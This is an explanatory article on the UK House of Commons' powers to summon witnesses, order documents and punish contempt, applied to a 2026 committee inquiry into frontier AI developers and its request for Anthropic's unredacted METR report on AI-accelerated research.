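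Employees of a foreign company's British office are therefore in the same position as anyone else in the country. If Anthropic had declined to take part, the committee could have ordered Pip White, the company's head for the UK and Ireland, to attend, even though her employer is American and her managers are abroad. But a local manager can only tell the committee what they know, which may not include the internal discussion about whether a model was safe to release.

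Google DeepMind is the only one of the four developers with its headquarters in London, where its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has spent most of his career. A committee can order him to attend while he is in the country, just as it can order the head of any British company. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta work in California.

Select committees do travel abroad, but older editions of Erskine May state that a committee sitting overseas cannot exercise its power to send for persons. It can only invite people to meet it informally. MPs who flew to San Francisco could perhaps learn a lot from the engineers there, but they could not summon them the way they can summon someone working in London.

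A stronger form of inquiry would not have solved this problem either. Solicitors Journal gives the example of Jane MacLeod, the Post Office's former general counsel, whom the statutory inquiry into the Post Office's Horizon computer system wanted to question. She lived in Australia, so the inquiry could not compel her to attend and removed her from its timetable. Its chair, Sir Wyn Williams, said it had received enough documents to establish the facts of her involvement without her. An inquiry that lacked such documents would not have that option.

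### Murdoch, Zuckerberg and Musk

The Murdoch case is the best evidence that a summons can work on powerful people. In July 2011, during the scandal over phone hacking at the News of the World, the Commons Culture, Media and Sport Committee invited Rupert Murdoch, his son James and Rebekah Brooks, who ran the family's British newspapers. Rupert Murdoch replied that he could not attend on the proposed date, and James offered a date in August. The committee issued a summons on 14 July. Both men agreed that day to attend, and they gave evidence on 19 July.

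Rupert Murdoch was an American citizen, but his nationality made no difference because he was in London when the committee summoned him. The witnesses complied, so the committee did not have to enforce the summons. The committee's chair, John Whittingdale, later told the House that it had not been at all clear what would have happened if they had failed to respond.

Murdoch also had a great deal to lose by refusing. Sir Bernard Jenkin, a Conservative MP on the Privileges Committee, argued in 2021 that Murdoch wanted to protect his reputation and that his broadcasting interests' licence was under threat. Ofcom, the regulator, must be satisfied that a broadcaster is fit to hold a licence, and defying Parliament would have hurt his case. Frontier AI developers need no such licence in Britain. They have reasons to stay on good terms with the government, and both Anthropic and OpenAI signed cooperation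 agreements with it in 2025, but no official can stop them from operating because an executive has defied a committee.

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, refused to give evidence to the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee. The committee had asked him to appear in March 2018, after news broke that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the personal data of millions of Facebook users. Facebook offered other senior staff, and its chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, appeared in April. The committee was dissatisfied with his answers, and its chair, Damian Collins, warned that it would issue a formal summons the next time Zuckerberg was in the UK. In the meantime, Zuckerberg testified to the US Congress and met leaders of the European Parliament, but he did not appear before the committee.

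Collins tried adding other countries' authority to his own. In November 2018 his committee sat with parliamentarians from eight other countries and set out an empty chair for Zuckerberg, a photograph of which circulated worldwide. Facebook sent Richard Allan, a vice-president. The empty chair embarrassed the company but added no evidence, and it is doubtful that any British rule could have made Zuckerberg attend. Jenkin told the Privileges Committee the following year that he found it difficult to see any remedy for foreign executives who decline, particularly Americans, because it is so hard to extradite anyone from the United States for a political purpose. He also pointed out that Zuckerberg and the chief executive of Kraft, the American food company that bought Cadbury, had at least sent representatives.

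SITC also failed to get Elon Musk to give evidence. After the riots of summer 2024, the committee opened an inquiry into social media and misinformation, and that November its chair, Chi Onwurah, said she wanted to question Musk, the owner of X. Some headlines said that MPs would summon him, as headlines also said of the AI companies two years later. Musk replied on X that MPs would themselves be summoned to the United States to explain their censorship of Americans. In February 2025, X sent its senior director for government affairs to give evidence. Musk also founded xAI, which develops frontier models but was not one of the four companies the BIST Committee invited in 2026.

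Murdoch was in London and had a British licence to worry about, whereas Zuckerberg and Musk were abroad and their companies could operate in Britain without one. The leaders of the American AI developers are in much the same position as Zuckerberg and Musk. A committee might still persuade them to come, since Dario Amodei and Sam Altman have both spoken publicly about the dangers of their own technology and might find it awkward to refuse to discuss those dangers with elected politicians.

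### MPs and peers

The committee could not have compelled Anthropic's witness on 13 October, Lord Booth-Smith, to attend, even though he was in Britain, because he is a peer. The Lords standing order reproduced in UK Parliament's *Lords’ attendance at Commons select committees* (2025) gives any peer requested by a Commons committee the leave of the House to attend "if the Lord thinks fit". The Commons have a matching rule for MPs asked to appear before Lords committees, as UK Parliament's *Members (attendance at Lords select committees)* (2022) shows. Neither House can order the other's members to attend. Baroness Amos, then Leader of the Lords, said in a written answer published by UK Parliament (2004) that a peer is free to judge whether to accept such an invitation.

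The rule has no exception for peers with outside jobs, which has caused difficulty for Commons committees before. The Commons European Scrutiny Committee wanted to hear from Lord Patten, the chairman of the BBC, and Lord Hall, its director general, but both were reluctant. Johnson told the Privileges Committee in 2021 that both men regularly gave evidence to the Culture, Media and Sport Committee, but on this occasion were concerned about the BBC's editorial independence before an election. Chris Bryant, who chaired the 2021 hearing, recalled a former minister in the Lords, whose name he could not remember, who had gone to run a Russian business. The Foreign Affairs Committee had needed nearly 18 months to get him to appear.

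Alberto Costa, another member of the Privileges Committee, suggested that a committee should be able to call a peer in his capacity as a director or office-holder. Lord Judge agreed, saying he would not support an arrangement in which a peer could stay away while his managing director had to attend. Lord Gardiner, the Senior Deputy Speaker of the Lords, thought there should be very compelling reasons before anyone changed the convention. Bryant suggested that the two Houses might reach an agreement without legislation. The Privileges Committee's own proposals did not change the exemption because, as the committee explained at another hearing, it was trying to enforce the existing power and was not seeking a new one over ministers or peers. Under the Lords rule as printed in October 2025, peers still decide for themselves whether to attend.

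This made little practical difference to the 13 October hearing. Lord Booth-Smith attended, and if he had refused, the committee could have turned to Pip White, to whom it had originally addressed its letter. There is no sign that Anthropic chose him for his immunity from summons, since a former Downing Street chief of staff is an obvious person to send to a parliamentary committee. Technology companies hire people who know Westminster, and some of them are peers. Lord Allan of Hallam, who represented Facebook at the 2018 hearing with the empty chair, was also a former politician working in policy.

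The exemption would matter more if a committee wanted information that only the peer had. Suppose Lord Booth-Smith had told MPs something on 13 October that later proved incomplete. They could invite him back to explain it, but he could decline. The committee could order another Anthropic employee in Britain to attend instead, but that person might truthfully say they had not been at the relevant meeting. A company could in principle protect a sensitive subject by making a peer responsible for it, though this would be an unusual arrangement and a committee would quickly point it out.

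### Insisting on a chief executive

A Commons committee's power to require attendance applies to individuals, and the committee chooses which ones. It does not have to accept the person a company offers. Committees usually let government departments choose which officials to send, but that custom does not apply to companies.

In 2016 the BIST Committee's predecessor, the Business, Innovation and Skills Committee, insisted on hearing from Mike Ashley, the founder of the retailer Sports Direct, about working conditions at the company. Ashley said in a statement quoted by Fieldfisher that he intended to challenge the committee's order, but he appeared that June. The committee was in a strong position because Ashley lived in Britain, his business was British, and the inquiry was about how he ran it.

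The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST) Committee did not try anything like this in 2026. Koopman lists the recipients of its letters as Tom Duff Gordon at OpenAI, Pip White at Anthropic, Koray Kavukcuoglu at Google DeepMind and Derya Matras at Meta. None of them was a chief executive, and the committee asked only for "an appropriate representative", which left each company free to send someone else. Three companies did, and Duff Gordon is the only one of the four addressees on the committee's published witness list.

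Meta sent Rob Sherman, who is responsible for the company's policy worldwide, in place of Matras, who runs its business in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Sherman's role was closer to what the committee had said it would ask about. The change at Google DeepMind was a greater loss to the committee. The company sent Owen Larter, who works on policy, instead of Kavukcuoglu, a senior vice-president with a background in research who could have answered technical questions. The committee could have written back to say that it wanted Kavukcuoglu, and if he was in the UK it could have backed the request with an order.

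A committee would have to wait until Altman or Amodei visited Britain before ordering him to attend. When Collins threatened to summon Zuckerberg, he assumed that Zuckerberg would return to Britain, and chief executives of AI companies do come to London to meet ministers and open offices. The order would still have to set a date for the hearing, and the executive could fly home before then. The committee would also risk showing other reluctant witnesses that an order could be ignored.

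MPs disagree about whether evidence from a chief executive is worth such trouble. In 2019 Jenkin told the Privileges Committee that the people committees really need are those who are responsible for public policy or public money, or who have a public role and a reputation to defend, and that these people come anyway. When a witness is reluctant, he said, a committee should ask whether a fuss is worth it. Bryant, giving evidence beside him, disagreed with all of this. He said his constituents expect MPs to question those who run major corporations, because such people have a great deal of power over their lives. Another witness to the same inquiry warned that if attendance became voluntary, committees would hear only from "the fearful and the willing", a phrase that UK Parliament's transcript credits to Eve Samson, a Commons official.

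Bryant's argument is the stronger one for frontier AI. No British regulator can overrule a developer on safety grounds, so the final decision to release a model usually rests with the developer's chief executive. Altman could tell MPs how much risk he was prepared to accept and why. His company's engineers would still be better able to answer technical questions, and a committee can order any who work in London to attend.

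## What documents a committee can require

A Commons committee can order a private company to hand over documents, under the same power that lets it order people to attend. Under parliamentary law, commercial confidentiality, a contract or a foreign court's order is not a valid reason to refuse. But the power applies only within the UK, so the committee has to find someone in the UK who holds the document. In 2018 a committee used this approach to obtain internal Facebook documents from a businessman visiting London. In December 2026 the BIST Committee was asking Anthropic for one report, but had not ordered the company to hand it over.

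At the hearing of 13 October, MPs had only the competing accounts of former employees and company representatives. Documents could settle some of the questions left open. An internal email or test log is usually better evidence than either side's account, because whoever wrote it did not expect MPs to read it.

### Letters and orders

A committee that wants papers from a company nearly always starts with a letter from its chair. Many companies comply, or send part of the material with an explanation. The letter is only a request, so a company that declines has not disobeyed an order. The committee's members can then agree a formal order that describes the documents and sets out who must produce them and by when. As with an order to attend, the chair signs it but cannot make it alone. Disobeying it may be a contempt of Parliament.

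Committees are at a disadvantage because they have to describe the documents they want. In most large civil cases in England, each side must disclose the relevant documents it holds, including those that damage its own case. Committees have no such procedure, so they can order only documents that they know or guess exist. They usually learn about these from journalists, lawsuits or former employees. If Daniel Kokotajlo had given MPs the title of a paper that he says OpenAI stopped its staff from publishing, they could have asked OpenAI for it by name.

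Committees can also get documents more easily from a company that has no business left to protect. After the construction company Carillion collapsed in January 2018, two Commons committees obtained and published its board minutes, and used them to test what the directors had said. Carillion was in liquidation by then, so it had no competitors to worry about. An AI developer that is still trading and competing with rivals will resist much harder.

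### Whether confidentiality is an excuse

Under Erskine May, witnesses cannot refuse to answer a question on the grounds that they might face a civil action, have sworn an oath of secrecy, or were told something in confidence by a client. Even a solicitor has no right to refuse. The same reasoning applies to documents, since any company could otherwise withhold its papers from Parliament by signing a confidentiality agreement.

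Foreign court orders do not bind Parliament, but they do bind the person holding the documents. If that person gives the documents to a committee, they may have to justify the disclosure to a judge in their home country, where the committee can do little to protect them.

Committees often accept excuses they could reject, because they depend on the House to back them if a dispute escalates and on companies to cooperate with the next inquiry. During the phone-hacking scandal in 2011, the law firm Harbottle & Lewis said that its duty of confidence to News International, the Murdochs' British newspaper company, prevented it from explaining its review of emails. The Culture, Media and Sport Committee could have insisted on an explanation. Instead, News International, under heavy public pressure, released the firm from part of its duty, and the firm sent the committee a long written account.

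The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates banks' conduct, commissioned an outside firm to examine how a unit of the Royal Bank of Scotland treated struggling small businesses. The FCA published a summary but resisted releasing the full report, partly because of legal limits on disclosing confidential information. The Treasury Committee first had a barrister, Andrew Green QC, check the summary against the full report, and he said the summary was fair. In February 2018 the committee ordered the FCA to produce the report anyway, and published it within days.

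Both that dispute and the one with Anthropic concern an outsider's report on a company, where the report has a full version and a public one. But the FCA is a British public body whose chief executive is based in London and appears before the Treasury Committee several times a year, so it could not realistically have resisted an order.

### Receiving documents in confidence

Once a committee accepts a document as evidence, it decides whether to publish it. The company can ask for confidentiality, preferably before sending the document. Members can agree to keep the whole document private or to publish it without certain passages. The law protects members if they publish, and a company could not get an injunction from an English court to stop them.

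The company therefore has to trust the committee to keep its promise of confidentiality, because no court would enforce it. Committees normally keep such promises, since witnesses would otherwise stop confiding in them. The Freedom of Information Act gives firmer protection against disclosure to outsiders. It exempts material whose disclosure would infringe parliamentary privilege, and the Speaker can issue a certificate confirming conclusively that the exemption applies.

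For a frontier AI developer that gives documents to a committee, theft is probably a greater risk than publication. In June 2017, attackers got into as many as 90 parliamentary email accounts. Eleven MPs and their staff would be an attractive target if they held electronic copies of a document describing how Anthropic trains its models. A committee can reduce this risk by having members read a numbered paper copy in a locked room or, as the Treasury Committee did, by sending one adviser to read the document.

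Confidential evidence is also awkward to use. A committee can use it to shape its questions and recommendations, but cannot set it out for readers to judge. If MPs report that they are worried by material they cannot describe, the public has to trust them on a technical matter in which few MPs are expert.

### What METR found at Anthropic

Byrne wants the full version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which came out on 5 November. It deals with whether AI is speeding up the research that produces better AI. If it is, each generation of models could help build the next one sooner, and governments would have less time to respond.

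METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work occupied the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, who interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mainly for analysing the data. METR's access was unusually deep, and it lists scores of internal models and forecasts for a future one among the material it saw, in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that METR still did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or its unreleased models.

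The headline finding is that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, which Scripps News reported the same day in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). The finding covers tasks with clear right answers, and how far it holds for messier work is uncertain.

METR measured the pace with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. METR estimates that the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations for this gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or the company may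 tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR's overall estimate was roughly double, though it said it would not be surprised by a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but calls this a guess. It is more confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change. Lorica adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. This is arguably the most important finding for a legislature, which needs to know how long it has to act, but according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

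### What Anthropic removed

METR says at the top of its assessment that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but that METR could disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended heavily on the missing material. METR was free to state its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them.

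These are fairly good terms for an outside reviewer. Readers know that something is missing, and METR supplies a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it warns that some redactions are hard to describe without revealing what they cover. The table is also useful to the BIST Committee because it is close to a list of the documents that a court would make a company produce and that a committee normally has to do without. If MPs cannot get the whole report, they can use the table to ask for particular items.

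The redactions prevent outsiders from checking METR's reasoning. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that its full case is stronger than the part it could publish. He may be right, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to fit it together. Reading the full version might therefore give MPs more detail without making them any more certain.

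The missing evidence could still matter a great deal on one question, which is whether Anthropic has met the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling more dangerous models. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic meets the threshold when it sees or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic had just told prospective investors, in a filing for its stock market listing, that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. She works at METR but took no part in the project and had not seen the unredacted report.

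METR's central estimate of 1.9 is almost exactly at the threshold, and its range of estimates extends well to either side. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, raises a similar doubt about Anthropic's models as of 15 July. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Committees should ask questions such as whether a company has crossed its own threshold, particularly in a country with no legal threshold. At the moment only Anthropic and METR can see most of the evidence.

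### The letters of 27 November and 4 December

Byrne wrote to Pip White at Anthropic on 27 November. According to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026), he asked for the complete report by 4 December or, failing that, an explanation of each redaction. "Demands" in the title is too strong, as "summoned" was in September, because one MP had written on behalf of his committee, and neither the House nor the committee had ordered anything.

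White answered on the day of the deadline. She cited commercial sensitivity for all the redactions and did not address them individually. She did not claim that any contract or court order prevented disclosure, which would have been hard to argue because the right to redact was Anthropic's own to waive. She called the loss of outside verification "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess", which leaves the company some room to change its mind.

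White also mentioned a new essay by Dario Amodei proposing five principles for AI safety legislation. One is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their own successors. This weakens her refusal, because a parliament that wants to legislate for such a limit has to know how to measure the speed. Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from the most detailed attempt so far to measure it.

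Byrne replied within hours. He argued that the pace of AI development and AI's role in improving itself are matters of significant public interest, and that Anthropic itself had described the findings as serious. He wrote that White's reasoning reinforced concerns that companies were "prioritising competition with their peers over public safety". He then narrowed his request to a confidential copy by 11 December.

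Byrne's remark about competition is a little unfair. If the redacted passages would help other developers move faster, publishing them might speed up the race that worries his committee, so Anthropic has a safety argument for secrecy as well as a commercial one. Outsiders can't easily separate the two, and a company has a strong incentive to present a commercial argument as a safety one. But both are arguments against publication, which Byrne had stopped asking for.

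Anthropic could still object that a confidential copy might leak, or that other parliaments would want one too. It could also point out that METR's access was voluntary. If developers learn that politicians may end up with whatever they show an outside evaluator, they may show the next evaluator less. The committee could therefore win this argument but find much less information in METR's next report. Mowshowitz, a critic of how fast AI companies are moving, would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if there would otherwise have been no report.

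This is a serious objection to routinely forcing disclosure, but it is less persuasive against this request, because the committee has asked for one finished document, offered confidentiality and left Anthropic free to propose safeguards. Sending an adviser to read the report at Anthropic's London office would remove most of the risk of a leak. Commons committees can appoint specialist advisers, and this one would need to, given how much trouble METR had interpreting the same material.

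The committee had announced no formal order by 6 December. Byrne ended his letter of 4 December by saying he would be "grateful" for a copy, and he cited no power to require one. Anthropic had therefore refused only a request and was not in contempt.

If the members agree an order, White is the obvious person to receive it. She may not have the unredacted report, however, and Anthropic may well restrict it to a few people in San Francisco. If so, she could truthfully answer that she cannot produce it. It is unclear whether a committee can require a British employee to fetch a document that an American parent company controls, and Anthropic's lawyers would argue that it cannot. The US Congress would not face this difficulty, because Anthropic is an American company with its headquarters in California. Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress should subpoena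 the company.

### How MPs got Facebook's documents in 2018

Six4Three was a small American company whose app searched the photographs of a user's Facebook friends for pictures of them in swimwear. In 2015, Facebook cut off the data the app relied on, and Six4Three sued in California. The lawsuit gave its lawyers access to internal Facebook emails, which the court sealed.

In November 2018 the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee learned that Six4Three's founder, Ted Kramer, was in London on business. The committee's chair, Damian Collins, had spent eight months trying unsuccessfully to get Mark Zuckerberg to give evidence. The committee ordered Kramer to hand over the documents, and the Serjeant at Arms sent someone to Kramer's hotel with a final warning and a two-hour deadline. When Kramer missed the deadline, officials escorted him to Parliament and told him that he risked a fine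 or imprisonment. His lawyers later told the Californian court that he panicked in Collins's office and copied files from an online folder onto a USB stick.

Facebook asked the committee to return the documents without reading them. Collins refused, and on 5 December the committee published about 250 pages. They showed that Facebook had continued to give some companies, including Netflix and Airbnb, special access to users' data after restricting it for others. In a 2013 exchange, an executive proposed cutting off Vine, a video app owned by Facebook's rival Twitter, and Zuckerberg replied, "Yup, go for it." Facebook complained that Six4Three had picked the documents to tell a misleading story, which is quite possible, since they came from its opponent in a lawsuit. Even so, no policy executive would have volunteered that exchange at a hearing.

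The Californian court's seal did not affect the committee's right to the documents, but Kramer faced consequences at home for handing them over. The judge, Raymond Swope, called what had happened "unconscionable" and ordered him to surrender his laptop for examination.

### Why the same method would be harder now

Like Collins in 2018, the BIST Committee knows exactly which document it wants and has the power to order its production. Most of the other circumstances that helped him are missing.

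Kramer was in London and could open the files there, and the location of the servers does not seem to have mattered. Anthropic employs many people in London, but the committee does not know whether any of them can open the unredacted report, and the company has had since 27 November to make sure they cannot. Facebook had no such warning, and the committee already had the documents by the time Facebook could object.

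Kramer also had no reason to protect Facebook, which he was suing. Facebook later accused Six4Three of engineering the disclosure. Whether or not that is true, the committee was taking Facebook's secrets from an opponent, while this time it is asking Anthropic for its own. Anthropic also has lawyers and weeks to consult them, whereas Kramer had two hours and was far from home.

METR is the closest equivalent to Six4Three, because it too has seen another company's confidential material. But it is based in California and depends on AI companies' trust for almost everything it does. If a METR researcher passed through London with the full report on a laptop, they would be in much the same position as Kramer, and the committee could serve them with an order for it. The committee would probably get the document, but it would also give every AI developer a reason to refuse METR access, and British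 MPs would lose one of their few independent sources on what happens inside these companies.

Despite the owner's objections, the 2018 committee published the documents it had obtained. Collins had promised Facebook nothing, but Byrne has offered Anthropic confidentiality from the start of his second request. If Anthropic doubts that offer, then before handing anything over it can ask the committee to agree formally who may read the report, where they may read it, and what they may take away.

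## What happens when a witness refuses or misleads

A select committee cannot punish a witness who disobeys its order or lies to it. It can only refer the matter to the House of Commons, which decides whether the witness has committed a contempt and how to respond. The House once fined and imprisoned people for contempt, but it has not done either to a non-member since the nineteenth century. In its two modern cases against select committee witnesses, it only passed resolutions expressing disapproval. An AI company deciding whether to cooperate therefore has more to fear from the press, its investors and the government than from any penalty Parliament can impose.

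### From the committee to the House

The committee first reports to the House that someone has disobeyed or misled it. An MP then writes to the Speaker asking to raise the report as a matter of privilege. If the Speaker agrees, the House debates a motion on it ahead of the day's other business, so the government cannot block the debate by refusing to find time for it.

On 7 June 2018, for example, the House ordered Dominic Cummings, the former Vote Leave campaign director, to attend the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee. The committee reported on 20 June that he had not complied. The Leader of the House, the minister who manages government business in the Commons, then wrote to the Speaker and moved the motion on 28 June, according to the debate on Parallel Parliament (2018).

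At this stage MPs vote only on whether to send the case to the Committee of Privileges, not on whether anyone has committed a contempt. The Speaker, Sir Lindsay Hoyle, reminded them of this in April 2026, before a debate on referring the then Prime Minister (Parallel Parliament, *Referral of Prime Minister to Committee of Privileges Debate*, 2026).

The Committee of Privileges, a small group of MPs from several parties, then investigates. It gathers evidence, invites the accused person to respond, and reports on whether they committed a contempt and what the House should do. The House debates the report and can accept, amend or reject it.

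A complaint against an AI company would therefore have to win two votes in a House where the government has a majority. Ministers would dislike a public fight with a developer whose models AISI wants to test, but they would probably find it more embarrassing to vote down a cross-party committee. MPs also usually agree to such referrals without much argument.

### Fines, prison and the Bar of the House

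The Commons last fined someone in 1666. About a century later the Lord Chief Justice, Lord Mansfield, said it had no power to fine anyone.

The House of Commons last imprisoned a non-member in 1880, when it jailed Charles Grissell for claiming that he could control a committee's decision on a bill for a bridge over the Thames. The Commons can hold a prisoner only until the parliamentary session ends, so someone imprisoned late in a session would be held only briefly.

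The mildest of the old penalties was a reprimand at the Bar of the House, the line in the Chamber that non-members may not cross during a sitting. John Junor, editor of the Sunday Express, appeared at the Bar in January 1957 after his paper accused MPs of awarding themselves generous petrol allowances during the rationing that followed the Suez crisis. He apologised and the House took no further action, although histories usually cite his case as the last reprimand.

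No statute has abolished the House of Commons' powers to fine and imprison, but disuse is one reason to doubt that the House could use them now. Sir Bernard Jenkin said they had effectively become unenforceable when he presented the Committee of Privileges' conclusions to the Commons in June 2022, according to the text in Streetguide's *Parliamentary Debate*.

The other reason is fairness. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights entitles anyone facing a criminal charge to a hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal. In a contempt case, the House makes the complaint, judges it and chooses the sentence, and some of the MPs voting may already have criticised the witness in public. In *Demicoli v Malta* (1991), the European Court of Human Rights found that a similar procedure had breached the defendant's right to a fair trial. Malta's parliament had punished the editor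 of a satirical magazine for mocking two of its members, who took part in the proceedings against him.

The Human Rights Act exempts Parliament from the duties it places on public authorities, so someone jailed by the House might get little help from an English court. They could still take the United Kingdom to the European Court of Human Rights. MPs seem very unlikely to risk such a case to jail a company's head of policy over a missing document.

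Two joint committees of MPs and peers disagreed about how to enforce Parliament's powers. The first, in 1999, wanted legislation to support them, while the second, in 2013, thought Parliament should assert the powers it already had. In its response to the second committee, the UK Government agreed that Parliament should not make contempt a crime, and supported a published procedure that would meet modern standards of fairness. Neither plan produced a penalty that the House could confidently use. In 2021, Jacob Rees-Mogg, then Leader of the House, was still discussing powers that might be "more theoretical than actual", in evidence reproduced in UKPOL's *Jacob Rees-Mogg*.

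### Misleading a committee: Colin Myler and Tom Crone

In 2009 Colin Myler, the editor of the News of the World, and Tom Crone, its senior lawyer, gave evidence on phone hacking to the Culture, Media and Sport Committee. In 2012 the committee concluded that both men and a third witness, the executive Les Hinton, had misled it. The House referred the matter to the Committee of Privileges that May.

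The investigation took more than four years because the committee waited for related court cases to finish and a general election intervened. Its report, which Inforrm (2016) summarised, found that Myler and Crone had both answered questions falsely about their knowledge of evidence that other employees were involved in hacking. It also found that Crone had misled MPs about the importance of confidentiality in the paper's settlement with Gordon Taylor, a football official who had sued over the hacking of his phone. The committee did not find Hinton in contempt.

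BBC News' *Phone hacking* reported that both men rejected the findings and that this was believed to be the first contempt finding in decades. On 27 October 2016 the House passed a motion that "formally admonishes" them, which the Labour MP Vaz (2016) quoted in *Valerie responds to the Privileges Committee's Report*. They did not have to appear at the Bar of the House or pay anything. By then, more than seven years had passed since they gave evidence, and the newspaper had been closed since 2011.

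A misleading answer is much harder for a committee to deal with than a failure to attend, because proving a lie means showing what the witness knew when they spoke. MPs made progress against Myler and Crone because documents emerged after the hearing, including a barrister's 2008 advice to the newspaper that there was strong evidence against other journalists. The committee would have struggled to make its case without the lawsuits and police investigations that exposed the scandal.

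Suppose an AI company's head of policy tells MPs that the company's safety team has never objected to the release of a model, and an internal email later shows that it did. The witness may not have known about the objection, which would make contempt harder to establish. A company therefore reduces its risk of a contempt finding, intentionally or not, by sending a witness who has no part in technical decisions.

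### Refusing to attend: Dominic Cummings

The Committee of Privileges found that Cummings had committed two contempts, first by disobeying an order from the committee investigating fake news and then by disobeying one from the House. It decided that his evidence was relevant to the fake news inquiry and that his absence had significantly interfered with it. According to BBC News' *Vote Leave's Dominic Cummings 'in contempt of Parliament'*, the Committee of Privileges also regretted his tone and said he had not responded during its investigation. Cummings said he had corresponded with it by email.

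On 2 April 2019 the House endorsed these conclusions and admonished him (Parallel Parliament, 2019). Less than four months later he became the Prime Minister's chief adviser. In *Will they come when you do call for them?*, Paul Evans (2021), a former Clerk of Committees in the Commons, treats the case as the moment when the bluff failed. He compares a summons to the black spot in *Treasure Island*, which terrifies one pirate and leaves another unimpressed.

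The admonishment has not kept Cummings away from Parliament. On 14 October 2026, the day after the BIST Committee's hearing with AI companies, he gave evidence on constitutional safeguards to a Lords committee (Constitution Committee, *The UK’s constitutional safeguards*, 2026). Committees still find him useful as a witness, and he has attended when it suited him.

Cummings's case is the better guide to what an AI company's employee would face for ignoring an order. Almost ten months passed between the House's order and its final vote, even though there was hardly anything to investigate, since Cummings did not dispute that he had stayed away. If Pip White of Anthropic disobeyed an order for the METR report early in 2027, the House might admonish her towards the end of that year. By then the research in the report would be a year old, and Anthropic would probably have released several more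 models.

### A public body in contempt, 2026

The Committee of Privileges made another finding of contempt in July 2026, against the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. The parliamentary ombudsman had concluded that the commission mishandled two people's complaints about sexual abuse and exploitation, and she proposed to lay special reports before Parliament. The commission went to court to stop her from laying them.

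In September 2025 the House arranged to publish the reports and asked the Committee of Privileges to look at the commission's conduct. The committee found that the commission had tried to prevent Parliament from receiving criticism of the commission, as the legal journalist Rozenberg (2026) explains in *Charity Commission in contempt*. It recommended only that the commission's board apologise and that the chief executive, David Holdsworth, apologise for repeatedly telling the committee that the legal action was not meant to stop the reports.

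The commission's chair, Dame Julia Unwin, apologised "unreservedly" at once, before the House had debated the findings, according to Civil Society's *Commission apologises ‘unreservedly’ after being found in contempt of parliament* (2026). One of the complainants called for Holdsworth to resign. In August a minister, Baroness Twycross, declared full confidence in the commission's leadership, according to Civil Society's *Minister voices ‘full confidence’ in commission’s leadership after MPs’ criticism* (2026).

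A finding of contempt can therefore hurt even without a penalty. Unwin could apologise without damaging herself because she had not chaired the commission when it began the legal action. But a regulator would in any case find it very difficult to carry on while openly defying Parliament, because its powers come from statute, MPs examine its work, and ministers appoint its chair. An AI developer does not depend on Parliament in any of these ways. Twycross's answer also shows that ministers need not treat a contempt finding as a reason to act against anyone.

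### Evidence on oath

Under the Parliamentary Witnesses Oaths Act 1871, a committee can make witnesses swear to tell the truth. A witness who then knowingly lies may commit an offence under the Perjury Act 1911, which carries a maximum sentence of seven years in prison. This is formally a far heavier penalty than any the House can impose.

Committees rarely put witnesses under oath. In November 2011 the Public Accounts Committee surprised Whitehall by making Anthony Inglese, the tax authority's most senior lawyer, take an oath during questioning about a settlement with Goldman Sachs. Unsworn witnesses can still commit a contempt by lying, and the findings against Myler and Crone did not depend on an oath.

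Evans points out that nobody has ever used the 1871 Act's perjury offence against a select committee witness, and he finds it almost impossible to see how a court could apply it. Prosecutors would have to prove that the witness knowingly gave a false answer, and the defence would want to argue about what the MP's question meant. Article IX of the Bill of Rights 1689 bars courts from questioning proceedings in Parliament, which include committee hearings, so it seems to forbid the trial that a prosecution would require.

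The oath might still make a nervous witness more careful. But a company's lawyers would probably advise the witness to say "I don't know" more often, which would make it harder for MPs to learn how a developer tests its models. The oath would be most useful for narrow factual questions, such as when the company told AISI about an incident.

### The proposal for a criminal offence

After its 2016 vote on Myler and Crone, the House asked the Committee of Privileges to examine the whole question of enforcement. Elections and the Cummings case interrupted the work, and the committee published its proposals in May 2021. It had considered doing nothing, reasserting the old powers, or passing a law.

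The committee chose legislation because it thought it was too late for the House to reassert its powers convincingly, and it also rejected doing nothing. Inaction had some appeal, since most witnesses come anyway and a vague threat can be more frightening than a modest fine. But the committee agreed with Evans's written evidence, *Memorandum from Paul Evans, former Clerk of the Journals, House of Commons*, that inaction after so many public failures would amount to admitting that the penal powers no longer existed.

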